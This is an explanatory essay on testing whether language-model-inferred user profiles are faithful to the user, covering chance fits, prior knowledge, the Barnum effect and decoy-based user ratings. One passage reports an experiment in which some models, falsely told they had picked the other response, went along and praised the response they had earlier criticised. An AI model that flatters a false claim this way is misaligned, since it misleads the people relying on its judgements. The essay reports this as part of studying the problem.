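# Testing whether an inferred user profile is faithful to the user

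## What an inferred profile is and what would make it faithful

An inferred profile is a written description of a person's preferences that a language model produces from that person's past choices or behaviour. Researchers at universities and at companies such as Meta and Naver build these profiles to tailor assistants and recommendation services to individual users. Older methods store a user's tastes as a long list of numbers, which nobody can check by eye. Anyone can read a profile in plain language, and the person it describes can dispute it. But fluent text can easily convince people even when it is wrong about the person. A profile is faithful when it correctly describes what drives the person's choices.

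### From choices to a profile

The inferring model (the language model that writes the profile) starts from a choice history, which is the set of recorded choices behind the profile, usually pairs of options with one marked as chosen. In work on chat assistants, the options are two answers to the same question. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) often has only five to fifteen such pairs per user. Its inferring model first receives a question and its two answers without the user's pick. The model writes a guess about the user's tastes and a prediction of the pick, and the pipeline keeps this reasoning only where the prediction matches the recorded choice. The model is instructed to speculate by offering one to three hypotheses about the person, and is told that "It's okay to be wrong".

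Ryan and colleagues run this procedure ten times on random subsets of the history and keep the batch of reasoning that best predicts choices they had set aside. One more call to the model condenses that reasoning into a short persona. The persona, usually with a few of the user's past pairs, then goes into the prompt of a reward model, which scores candidate answers by how much a person is likely to prefer them. The set-aside choices provide a real but weak safeguard, because they make up only a fifth of each user's history. The median user from Chatbot Arena, one of the two data sources, supplied seven pairs, so only one or two were available for the check.

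Other systems take fewer steps. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model receives triples of query, chosen item and rejected item, summarises the preferences behind them, and merges the result with any earlier summary. The model then receives a second prompt with the summary and two new answers, and only has to pick the one the user would prefer. In *P-GenRM* (2026), the model does both steps in a single output, working out the user's "plausible preference criteria" (the prompt's wording) and scoring new responses against them.

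The resulting text reads smoothly. One profile in Ryan and colleagues' paper, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, describes a pragmatic person who "values clear, concise, and immediately actionable information", dislikes AI disclaimers and responds well to a welcoming tone. Each separate claim in a profile is a statement, and any of these statements could be false while the rest are true. Some statements are also stated reasons, which explain why the person chose as they did. For example, another persona in the same paper suggests that a user who likes concise answers is busy and short of time. That may be true, but the user's preference for a concise answer doesn't show how busy they were.

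Ryan and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a hidden function $R_u(q,\tau)$, the value that user $u$ places on answer $\tau$ to question $q$. A recorded choice reveals only the sign of $R_u(q,\tau_1)-R_u(q,\tau_2)$. It doesn't show how much the user cared or which feature of the answers made the difference. They call recovering that feature "preference attribution". Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate it with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. The choice alone fits a preference for names earlier in the alphabet just as well as it fits the reasons people assume, such as small classes or the liberal arts focus. Habits, impulses, constraints and context also affect choices, so some of what a history contains isn't preference.

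### Mara's eight choices

Mara, an invented user, chooses eight times between two answers from an assistant. In every pair, one answer is shorter, and one (often the same one) commits to a position while the other lists considerations on each side. Profile A is the statement "Mara wants short answers", and Profile B is the statement "Mara wants answers that commit to a position".

| Pairs | The answer Mara chose | Profile A: short answers | Profile B: answers that commit |
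|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | shorter and less hedged | fits | fits |
| 7 | shorter but more hedged | fits | does not fit |
| 8 | longer but less hedged | does not fit | fits |

Each profile fits seven of the eight choices. We will assume that B is true, that Mara doesn't care about length, and that she makes the opposite choice by mistake one time in five. Pair 7 was one of those mistakes. Her error rate also sets a consistency ceiling, the highest accuracy any profile can reach given how often the user repeats their own choices. Her ceiling is 80 percent, so even the true profile will miss one new choice in five on average.

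The standard model of such choices, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also use, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the probability that a person picks the first option over the second as

$$P=\sigma(\theta\cdot\delta),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $\delta$ lists how the two options differ on each feature and $\theta$ lists the weights the person puts on those features. Score brevity and commitment $+1$ when the first answer has the advantage and $-1$ when the second has it. Mara's true weights are then 0 for brevity and $\ln 4\approx 1.39$ for commitment, because $\sigma(1.39)=0.8$. Profile A, with the same allowance for mistakes, amounts to swapping the two weights. Under either version the probability of her eight recorded choices is $0.8^7\times 0.2\approx 0.042$. The history therefore gives no reason to favour the true profile over the false one, beyond whatever one already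 believed about people in general.

### Plausible, grounded, predictive, endorsed, faithful

A profile is plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is true of the person. Both of Mara's profiles are plausible, since many people want short answers and many want straight ones. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) had a model infer personas from single pairs of responses, then asked three doctoral students whether such a user was likely to exist. These personas describe hypothetical users, so one could be judged plausible without matching any particular person.

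A profile is grounded if identifiable items in the choice history support it. Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *GISTBench*, a benchmark from Meta, require a model to cite items from the user's history for each interest it names, and then check whether it has cited enough of them. The threshold might be three videos that the user watched at length. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs*, have a language model score much the same property. They call it truthfulness, which overstates what they measure, because the model compares the persona only with the logged evidence, not with the person. Statements can be plainly ungrounded. One sample persona in the prompts of Ryan and colleagues gives the user's age as late twenties or early thirties, although the reasoning printed above it concerns only a taste for detailed,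 interactive answers about meditation, morality and music.

A profile can be fully grounded in a user's history and still present a passing mood as a lasting preference. Suppose a man has had bad medical news and spends the evening asking an assistant questions, picking the gentler answer every time. The whole history supports the statement "Prefers gentle, reassuring answers", but a month later he wants survival figures, and the profile misleads any system that relies on it. The statement was too broad, and "Wanted reassurance that evening" would have been accurate. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing personalized reward models often make this kind of error by mixing stable traits with signals from one episode. Its own design tries to isolate the stable traits and then combine them with the current situation. Fostiropoulos and colleagues raise a smaller version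 of the problem, which is that a user who skips a video may be momentarily bored, or tired of the format, without disliking the subject.

A predictive profile helps a reader or a system guess choices that the model did not see when it inferred the profile. Some studies use weaker measures that don't test new choices. For example, Balepur and colleagues count a persona as accurate when a judge model, given the persona, picks the response that the persona was meant to explain, which measures only how well the persona fits the original choice.

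Success on new choices is a stronger result, but Choi and colleagues warn that it gives only limited assurance about the persona itself, and Mara's case shows why. Suppose the assistant's hedged answers are nearly always its long ones, so that brevity and commitment go together in 19 of every 20 new pairs. Profile A then predicts 77 percent of her choices and Profile B 80 percent, and the two disagree on only about two of every forty new pairs. Profile A does well because brevity happens to accompany commitment, and it would keep doing well until the developer trained the assistant to hedge briefly. On pairs that set a brief hedge against a longer, committed answer, A would be wrong four times in five. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models trained on many people's choices. These models can reward attributes that predict the labels but don't track quality,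 and they often favour longer answers even when these are no more helpful.

An endorsed profile is one that the user has read and accepts as a description of herself. For example, a model might infer that a woman "likes articles that challenge her views" from a handful of choices in which the challenging article also happened to be the better illustrated one. She might gladly endorse that profile because it describes the reader she wants to be, and then go on choosing articles that agree with her. Fostiropoulos and colleagues list this gap between expressed and behavioural preferences among the reasons why ground truth about users is hard to establish. The gap also matters for Ryan and colleagues, who check how faithful their personas are to real users by comparing them with a sentence or two that participants had written about what they most wanted from a language model. They treat those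 sentences as ground truth. Such self-descriptions are useful evidence, but they can also be aspirational, so the check is closer to a test of endorsement than of faithfulness.

A profile is faithful to the user when it names what drives this person's choices, so that it also holds for choices the inferring model did not use to write it. In the Bradley–Terry notation, it names the features that have weight in the person's own $\theta$. A rationalization, such as Profile A, is a stated reason that fits the choices it was written to explain but fails on new choices to which it applies. A faithful profile should also be predictive, up to the consistency ceiling, on choices that involve the driver it names. It need not be endorsed, since people sometimes reject true descriptions of themselves, or plausible, since some people have odd tastes. It could even be ungrounded, if the model guessed correctly.

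### The older sense of faithfulness

Research on explaining AI systems has long used "faithful" in a different sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and contrasts it with a plausible explanation, which merely convinces people. The paper's worst case is a judge in a criminal court who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that doesn't match how the model reached that prediction.

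A profile can be faithful in either of the two senses without being faithful in the other. If the inferring model relied on length in Mara's pairs, Profile A accurately describes the model's reasoning but is false about Mara. A different model might write Profile B mainly because "wants clear positions" is a stock phrase in text about users, and hardly use Mara's choices. That profile would be true of Mara, but describing it as a conclusion from her choices would misrepresent how the model produced it.

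Some of Jacovi and Goldberg's advice still applies to profiles. They warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, and give the example of an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the highlights look better when the answer is right, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Similarly, a profile that predicts well may not be faithful to the user. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. This suits profiles, because six of a profile's ten statements may be true and a seventh may be true only when the user is at work.

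Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement needs amending for user profiles. They exclude human judgement because people cannot see into the model, so their ratings measure only plausibility. That reason applies to a stranger rating Mara's profile, but Mara has some knowledge of why she chose as she did. Her knowledge is incomplete and perhaps flattering, so her verdict is fallible evidence. They also exclude human-provided correct answers, because a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. But a user profile is meant to explain the person's own choices, so new choices by that person are a proper test of it.

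### Four tests

An evaluator can test a profile in four ways. The first is to show it to Mara, perhaps alongside a decoy profile (someone else's or a generic one), and ask whether it describes her and what she would correct. The second is to perturb the choice history, which means deliberately changing it, such as by reversing some of her choices, and check whether the profile changes as it should. The third is to repeat the inference, on the same choices or a fresh sample of them, and measure stability, which is how similar the profile remains. The fourth is to give Mara diagnostic pairs, which are new pairs on which A and B predict different choices, and count how many each profile predicts correctly.

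## Why a convincing reason can be found for almost any choice

Mara's two profiles fit her eight choices equally well, and many readers would find either one convincing. This should happen often, because a short choice history fits many different reasons, and a fluent model can write a convincing account of each. So a convincing reason from a model is only weak evidence that the model has found the right one.

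A convincing reason is weaker evidence of truth the more often false reasons are also convincing. Suppose an inferring model's true reasons are convincing 95 percent of the time and its false ones 85 percent of the time (both figures are invented). A reader who thought a reason was 50 percent likely to be true should raise that to about 53 percent after finding it convincing. If false reasons were convincing only 10 percent of the time, the reader should raise it to about 90 percent. A convincing reason is therefore weak evidence only if many false reasons fit a typical history and models write them up well.

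### How many reasons fit by luck

Suppose that $k$ attributes distinguish the two options in each pair, such as length, warmth or the use of lists, and take one that plays no part in the person's choices. In each pair, the chosen option has an even chance of falling on either side of that attribute. A reason that cites the attribute fits perfectly if all $n$ choices fall on the same side. Either side will do, because a model can write "likes lists" as easily as "dislikes lists". The probability is therefore $2\times 2^{-n}=2^{1-n}$, and the number of irrelevant attributes that we should expect to fit perfectly is

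$$E_0=k\,2^{1-n}.$$

If we allow at most one exception, it can fall on any of the $n$ choices or on none of them. That gives $n+1$ acceptable patterns on each side instead of one, so for three or more choices

$$E_1=(n+1)\,k\,2^{1-n}.$$

With 50 attributes and eight choices, the two formulas give 0.39 and 3.5. The second figure applies to Mara, because each of her profiles misses one of the eight choices. The table gives results for other history lengths between five and fifteen pairs, the range Ryan and colleagues often had per user. The median for their Chatbot Arena users was seven.

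| Choices in the history | Irrelevant attributes (of 50) expected to fit perfectly | Expected to fit with at most one exception |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Fifteen choices seem like enough only if the person rarely makes mistakes. Mara makes a mistake one time in five, so about three of her fifteen choices should go against her true reason. If we allow three exceptions, we should expect about 1.8 irrelevant attributes to also fit her choices.

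The formula assumes, among other things, that every attribute differs in every pair. In practice many don't, which makes chance fits more common. If only four of Mara's eight pairs contain a joke in one answer and not in the other, then "likes humour" has only four choices to fit, and it fits them all by luck one time in 8 instead of one in 128.

Another assumption is that someone fixed the list of attributes in advance. A model inferring a profile is given the choices first and can then pick any attribute that fits them, including conditional ones. Balepur and colleagues suggest that a model with several examples could infer that a user wants short answers about news and long answers about food. People do have such preferences, but if there are ten ways to sort the questions by topic, 50 attributes yield 500 extra candidates of this kind, and about four will fit eight choices perfectly by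 luck.

The formula also treats the attributes as independent. If irrelevant attributes go together, as lists and headings might, the expected number of chance fits stays the same, but they come in clusters. Correlation with the true reason matters more. In the previous section's example, brevity accompanies commitment in 19 of every 20 pairs. Brevity then fits at least seven of eight choices by Mara 42 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for commitment, her true reason, and 7 percent for an unrelated attribute. Collecting more choices of the same sort separates brevity from commitment very slowly, which is why diagnostic pairs are useful.

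With a single choice, the formula gives $E_0=k$, so every attribute on which the two options differ fits the choice perfectly. In a footnote, Balepur and colleagues give the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The person may like vegetarian food, enthusiasm or brevity.

### Reasons for the chosen answer and for the rejected one

Balepur and colleagues also tested whether models can explain a preference for either response in a pair. They gave nine models (three versions each of Claude, GPT and Llama 3.1) a prompt with two responses, labelled one as the user's choice, and asked for a one-sentence persona that explained the choice. They then switched the labels and asked again. They sampled 300 pairs from each of four datasets, which gave 600 personas per dataset for each model. The datasets were BeaverTails (advice questions),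 Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit posts and replies), Anthropic HHH (conversations with an assistant) and Mnemonic (memory aids for vocabulary).

GPT-4o judged each persona's accuracy by picking the response that a user with that persona would prefer. Three doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, repeated 100 of these judgments and agreed with GPT-4o 90 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model, reached 91 percent accuracy, and its accuracy differed by only 0.06 between personas for chosen and rejected responses. Personas for rejected responses were usually somewhat less accurate, and accuracy was lowest on Mnemonic, where the model had to explain why a memory aid helps someone learn.

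The students also rated 80 personas from the BeaverTails data. They found the personas for both chosen and rejected responses plausible, though they thought those for rejected responses would describe slightly fewer people. When the researchers showed models the models' own personas for both responses, the models switched away from an initial preference for the chosen response 36 percent of the time and from an initial preference for the rejected response 49 percent of the time.

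Balepur and colleagues conclude from this that rejected responses suit other real users, whose needs are valid but less common, not that models make things up. In one of their examples, most people asking about a cake sale prefer an answer that simply recommends brownies, while a practical person might prefer one that also explains how to package them. This reading makes sense for their purpose, which is to train assistants that can serve many kinds of people.

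A profile, however, has to describe one particular person. Suppose a user wants the packaging advice but clicks on the simpler answer by mistake. A model given that click will describe him as someone who values simplicity. If he had clicked the answer he wanted, the model would have described him as practical. Each description would explain the recorded click and fit some real person, but only one is true of him. The model's ability to explain a click is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

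The experiment only partly supports the general argument. Balepur and colleagues filtered out low-quality responses from two of the datasets, so their results provide little evidence about pairs in which one answer is plainly bad. They also gave the model one pair at a time, and finding a single reason that covers eight arbitrary choices is harder than finding a reason for one. The chance-fit formula suggests that such reasons usually exist, but a model might not find them. Researchers can test whether models do by giving them reversed or randomized histories.

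### What newer models do

The nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. No one seems to have published a rerun of the test on current models, but some later experiments are similar.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether fifteen models would defend a choice they hadn't made. Each model compared two responses and explained its pick. Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine of the models almost always objected. The other six went along with the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of trials. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false claim it called the same response "focused, clear, and relevant".

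So models don't justify just anything, at least when the conversation contains evidence against it. Wu also ran a version in which the model had given its choice without any reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 52 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent, although six models still caught nearly every case. These experiments concern a model's own choices. A model inferring a user's profile is less able to object, because the history contains only the user's recorded picks, and often nothing in it would contradict an incorrectly recorded pick.

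There is also evidence that model-written reasons often fail to convince. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared real people's comments on designs with comments that GPT wrote in their place. Many of GPT's comments were nonsensical, and many of its justifications resembled impersonal guidelines, such as a general suggestion to improve accessibility for non-native speakers. Simulating people is a different task from explaining a choice someone has already made, but the result suggests that fluent models can't produce a convincing reason in every domain.

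Zhang and colleagues applied the persona-inference method of Balepur and colleagues to real individuals, using GPT-OSS-120B, a newer open model from OpenAI. They tested whether the personas helped a judge model predict what the same people chose in other conversations. On PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the judge was right 54.0 percent of the time with the personas and 56.3 percent without them. A different judge model scored 57.2 percent with them and 55.9 percent without. The margins of error were about 1.3 points, so the personas made little difference. These scores are far below the 91 percent that Llama reached when it only had to explain the pair it was shown. They don't prove that the personas were false, because a judge can fail to use a true persona and people's choices are noisy.

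### Prior knowledge about people

One objection is that nobody treats all fifty attributes as equally likely to explain a choice. Nobody would suggest, for example, that a student chose Brown over Penn State because Brown comes first alphabetically. People know roughly what others care about, and language models have learned much of this from human writing.

Wojtowicz and colleagues turned this knowledge into a method. They asked a model for the same number of reasons to choose each option in a pair, repeated this for many pairs, and had the model condense all the reasons into a short list of dimensions. The list had ten dimensions for moral dilemmas and for movies, and fifteen for wines and for answers from language models. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on movies, a preference model that used the list predicted new choices better than one that used random directions.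 This is good evidence that prior knowledge helps and that the reasons a model tends to write aren't just noise.

Even if we shorten the list to fifteen attributes, we should expect about one irrelevant attribute to fit eight choices with at most one exception. Any sensible list for assistant answers would probably include both brevity and commitment, so shortening it doesn't help us decide between Mara's profiles.

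Prior knowledge can also break the tie without telling us anything about Mara. Suppose people who want short answers are twice as common as people who want committed ones. Mara's choices favour neither profile, so if these are the only two candidates, Profile A has probability two thirds. This inference is correct given the available information, but it comes entirely from what other people are like. A model that reasons this way for every user will do well on average, but it will do worst for people with unusual tastes, who arguably have the most to gain from a personal profile.

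### Whether simplicity can settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. That doesn't help with Mara, because "wants short answers" and "wants answers that commit" are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that simplicity fails much more generally.

Suppose a person is described by a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour is $\pi=p(R)$. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. But for any $R$, there is some $p$ that produces exactly the observed behaviour. One such $p$ is the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the person wants.

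Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out some absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and some absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does; in another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment. A third takes the sensible explanation and reverses both the reward and the planner. In Mara's case, it would be that she hates committed answers and usually picks the opposite of what she wants. Reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the program, so a preference for simplicity gives little reason to choose the sensible explanation over the reversed one.

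This problem is worse than lucky fits because more data doesn't help. The probability of a lucky fit shrinks quickly as choices accumulate, but this problem remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Their result depends on the programming language, which has to be "reasonable", meaning that it can express a few basic operations briefly. They also only conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. One could reply that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might itself include her wants and habits of thought. The absurd explanations have to describe her behaviour, so they would then contain the sensible explanation and could hardly be much simpler. This reply has some force, but it doesn't address the mirror image.

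People regularly judge each other's motives and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Language models presumably pick up many of these from human text, so a model is unlikely to write that Mara hates the answers she keeps choosing. But the assumptions vary, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently.

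A milder version of the problem arises in ordinary profiles. Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every night. One profile could describe him as enjoying it, and another as wanting to read something better but giving in to habit. Both predict that he will read gossip tomorrow, so watching him for another year may not show which is right.

### Letting the model answer "no pattern"

Balepur and colleagues' prompt always requires a persona that explains why the user picked the chosen response, and it gives the model no option to decline. The models' success at explaining both answers may therefore come partly from following this instruction. If a model could answer "no pattern", it might do so when the history was too short or too random to support a reason, and any reason it did give would then be better evidence about the user.

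Wojtowicz and colleagues allow something like this at one step, where their model compares two options on a dimension and can rate the difference as negligible. That stops the model from inventing differences between options, but it doesn't show whether the person cared about a real difference.

The chance-fit formula shows why abstaining well is hard. If someone picks at random eight times, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attributes fits the choices with no more than one exception is 97 percent. A model that abstained only when no attribute fit this well would almost never abstain. Requiring a perfect fit would reduce the share of random histories with a false reason to 32 percent, but the model would also reject Mara's true reason five times in six, because she makes mistakes. Setting a sensible threshold requires a count of the attributes considered, which a model that writes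 the first good reason to come up doesn't have.

A model can also partly abstain. The best profile of Mara would state that she seems to want either short answers or answers that commit, and that her eight choices can't show which. A developer could also use it to decide what to ask her next. But it is less satisfying to read than Profile A, so a developer who chooses prompts by how good the profiles sound may well end up with Profile A.

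## Asking users whether the profile describes them

Mara may know whether she prefers short answers or answers that commit to a position, so the simplest test of a profile is to show it to her and ask. Researchers have run this test in very different ways, so an approval rate of 80 percent can be strong evidence that a profile is faithful or almost no evidence at all. It depends on who does the rating, whether they rate a whole profile or one statement at a time, what they are asked, and what they can compare the profile with.

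### Strangers as raters

Some studies ask other people instead of the person described. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues had models write profiles from people's online reviews of films and hotels. Five master's students then judged 50 film profiles and 50 hotel profiles. One of their four yes-or-no questions was whether the profile was relevant to the user, given the user's reviews. They answered yes for 90 percent of the film profiles and 87 percent of the hotel profiles. They also agreed closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

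Someone who has the reviews can usefully check whether a profile is grounded in them. But five students who read Mara's eight choices could all agree that "wants short answers" was relevant to her, even though that isn't what she wants.

### What one approval is worth

Suppose 80 percent of users accept their own profile. That sounds good until we learn that 60 percent also accept a stranger's (both figures are invented). An evaluator who didn't know whose profile a user was reading could then learn only a little from her approval. It would multiply the odds that the profile was hers by

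$$\frac{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{own profile})}{P(\text{accept}\mid\text{stranger's profile})}=\frac{0.8}{0.6}\approx 1.33.$$

If the odds started even, the probability would rise from 50 to 57 percent. A rejection would have a larger effect. It would halve the odds (0.2/0.4), lowering the probability to 33 percent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other invented acceptance rates.

| Users who accept their own profile | Users who accept a stranger's | An approval multiplies the odds by | A rejection multiplies the odds by |
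|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 10% | 5.0 | 0.56 |

Only half of the users in the last row accept their own profiles, but their approval is far better evidence than approval from the users in the row above. A developer who compared these two systems by approval rate alone would choose the wrong one. Calculating the ratio requires showing users decoy profiles, which most studies of inferred profiles don't do.

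### Forer's experiment

People accept descriptions of themselves that would fit almost anyone. For *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, he gave each student a personality sketch with the student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same thirteen statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book.

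The students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, on a scale from 0 to 5. Thirty-four of them gave it a 4 or a 5, and the average was 4.3. They also marked each of the thirteen statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average. All but one student accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only twelve accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

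Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two accepted all thirteen statements, so at least fourteen gave full marks to a sketch with at least one statement they hadn't accepted as true. Forer concluded that overall ratings of a sketch are likely to mislead more than ratings of specific statements. A single user rating of a ten-statement profile is likely to have the same problem.

Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, after the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the many replications and found that most people rate such sketches as good or excellent descriptions of themselves. People accept many of the statements because the statements are true of them and they have nothing to compare them with, and Dickson and Kelly reject the idea that this shows gullibility. In a chat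 assistant's user profile, "wants accurate answers" would be such a statement. Nearly every user would accept it, almost always correctly, but the assistant would learn nothing about any of them from it.

Dickson and Kelly also describe experiments in which researchers varied what they told people about the sketch. People usually rated it as more accurate when they believed it was written specifically for them. Users generally believe the same about an inferred profile, so an evaluator has to present the decoys as personal too.

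The wording of the question also matters. In a 1984 experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, Harris and Greene gave people a generic sketch, real results from a personality inventory, or inventory results with the scores reversed. People rated the generic sketch as more accurate than the real results, but also as less individual. A developer who asked only about accuracy would therefore have preferred the generic sketch. But in several other studies, people rated a generic sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general, so the evidence is mixed. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may separate accuracy from uniqueness only when asked to rate each one directly.

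### Favourable descriptions

People also accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones. Dickson and Kelly cite several experiments that found this and one that didn't. That experiment measured acceptance by having judges read people's comments.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) found a similar preference when people believed an AI system had assessed them. In the study, 238 people played a ten-round investment game with virtual money and then read predictions about their future investing. They believed one prediction came from an AI system that had analysed their play, and others from astrology and a personality test. In fact, Lee had fixed the predictions in advance and assigned them at random. Half the participants read that they would invest rationally and earn higher returns, and half that they would invest impulsively and earn lower ones.

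On a seven-point scale, the estimated rating for how valid the AI prediction seemed was 5.20 in the positive group and 3.83 in the negative group. The estimates for how personalized it seemed were 5.50 and 3.88. Lee reports these differences as increases of 36 and 42 percent, which is a little misleading because the scale starts at 1, but gaps of about one and a half points are still large. The source of the prediction mattered less. People rated the astrological predictions about two thirds of a point less valid than the AI ones, and the personality-based predictions about the same as the AI ones.

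Flattery may not be the whole explanation because, as Dickson and Kelly note, making a description more or less favourable can also change how many people it fits. More of Lee's participants may really have been careful investors than impulsive ones, and Lee included no genuine predictions that could separate the two explanations. Either way, an evaluator has to make the decoys as favourable as the real profile. "Values clear, actionable information" and "loses patience with detail" could both describe the same user's choices, but she would probably prefer the first description.

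### Deezer's listeners and their decoys

*Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) tested inferred profiles against decoys with 64 volunteers, all employees of the music streaming company Deezer. For each volunteer, the researchers took the most played tracks by the person's fifteen most played artists and had three models each write a profile from track details such as genre, year and country of origin. They did this for the last 30, 90, 180 and 365 days of listening, which produced twelve profiles per person. Each volunteer saw these twelve profiles and five decoys, picked at random from other people's profiles, in random order. For each one, they answered "How well does the following description match your music taste?" on a scale from 1 to 7.

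Some people give high ratings to everything, so Sguerra and colleagues didn't use the raw ratings as their measure. For each of a person's own profiles, they subtracted the median rating that the same person had given the decoys:

$$\delta_{u,i}=r_{u,i}-\operatorname{median}(\text{ratings by user } u \text{ of the five decoys}).$$

Suppose a listener rates one of her own profiles 5 and the decoys 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The median decoy rating is 3, so the profile scores 5 − 3 = 2. If a more generous listener also rated his own profile 5, but his median decoy rating was 5, his profile would score 0.

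People generally rated their own profiles above the decoys, so the profiles contained something specific to the listener, unlike Forer's sketch. Few studies of inferred profiles have shown this.

The choice of model affected the scores (p = 0.006), and Llama 3.2's profiles scored highest. Sguerra and colleagues suggest that style may explain much of this. Llama's profiles were the longest, averaging about 640 characters compared with about 400 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they often named artists and tracks even though the prompt discouraged it. One participant wrote that they preferred the profiles that named artists. People can easily recognise an artist they played last month, but this shows only that the profile is grounded in their listening, not that it correctly describes what they like about the music.

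The statistical test may also have included ratings of the decoy profiles. Its reported degrees of freedom imply 1,088 ratings, the total for all seventeen profiles per person, but people gave only 768 ratings to their own profiles. If the decoys were included, part of the difference between models could come from people liking one model's style regardless of whose profile it was.

The time window made no clear difference (p = 0.19), although a person's top tracks over 30 days overlap much less with their top tracks over a longer period than the top tracks from two long periods overlap with each other. Perhaps a month is enough to show what someone generally likes, or a single rating of a whole profile is too crude to pick up the difference. One participant complained that the profiles left out reggae, which they usually listen to a lot, and wondered whether the period was too short. Another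 wrote that about a fifth of the time the model had emphasized a genre they didn't care about, because they had streamed one track or artist heavily.

Listeners with narrow tastes gave their own profiles higher scores than listeners with broad tastes did. Sguerra and colleagues attribute this to fifteen tracks being able to represent narrow tastes more easily. The use of random decoys could also explain the difference. A listener who plays little except metal will find that most other people's profiles don't fit her at all and rate them very low, which raises the score of her own profile even if that profile is mediocre. A listener with broad tastes will find many of the decoys partly accurate. With random decoys, an evaluator can't tell how much of a high score comes from a good profile and how much from bad decoys.

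Sguerra and colleagues also checked whether the profiles that people rated highly were more useful for recommending music. For each person, they mixed ten tracks that the person had played but that hadn't gone into the profile with 1,000 tracks that the person hadn't played. A recommender ranked them by how well they matched the profile, and the researchers counted how many of the ten reached the top. Profiles with higher ratings did slightly better when Gemini or Llama had written them, but not when DeepSeek-R1 had. Longer time windows hadn't affected the ratings, but they helped the recommender for two of the three models, partly because the ten tracks came from the whole year.

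The weak relationship doesn't prove that the listeners were poor judges of their own taste. The recommender compared numerical versions of the profiles and tracks, and it could easily have missed something that a person would understand. The listener's rating and the recommender's success are both imperfect measures of whether a profile is faithful, so they can be weakly correlated even though they measure the same thing. But a developer can't substitute one for the other.

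### A survey about three videos

Surveys without decoys often report more impressive figures. For *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from Google surveyed thousands of US users of a large video platform. The researchers grouped each person's recently watched videos by topic, and a model wrote a short interest label for each group. Each participant saw three videos from one group and said whether they remembered watching them. Those who did then saw the label, and more than 80 percent of them said it summarized the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely".

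Users rated how closely the label summarized "the topic of these videos". A stranger who had watched the same three videos could have answered just as well, because the question was about the videos. For example, suppose a woman watched several episodes of a Bengali television series because her mother was visiting. She could truthfully answer "extremely closely" to a label that named the series, even if she never watched it again.

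In a second question, Wang and colleagues asked participants how interested they were in seeing more videos about the labelled topic, and 71 percent expressed strong interest. That is better evidence that the label had identified an interest and not just a subject. But Wang and colleagues didn't report how many participants would have been interested in a label written for someone else. Many would have been interested in a label like "funny animal videos", whoever it was written for.

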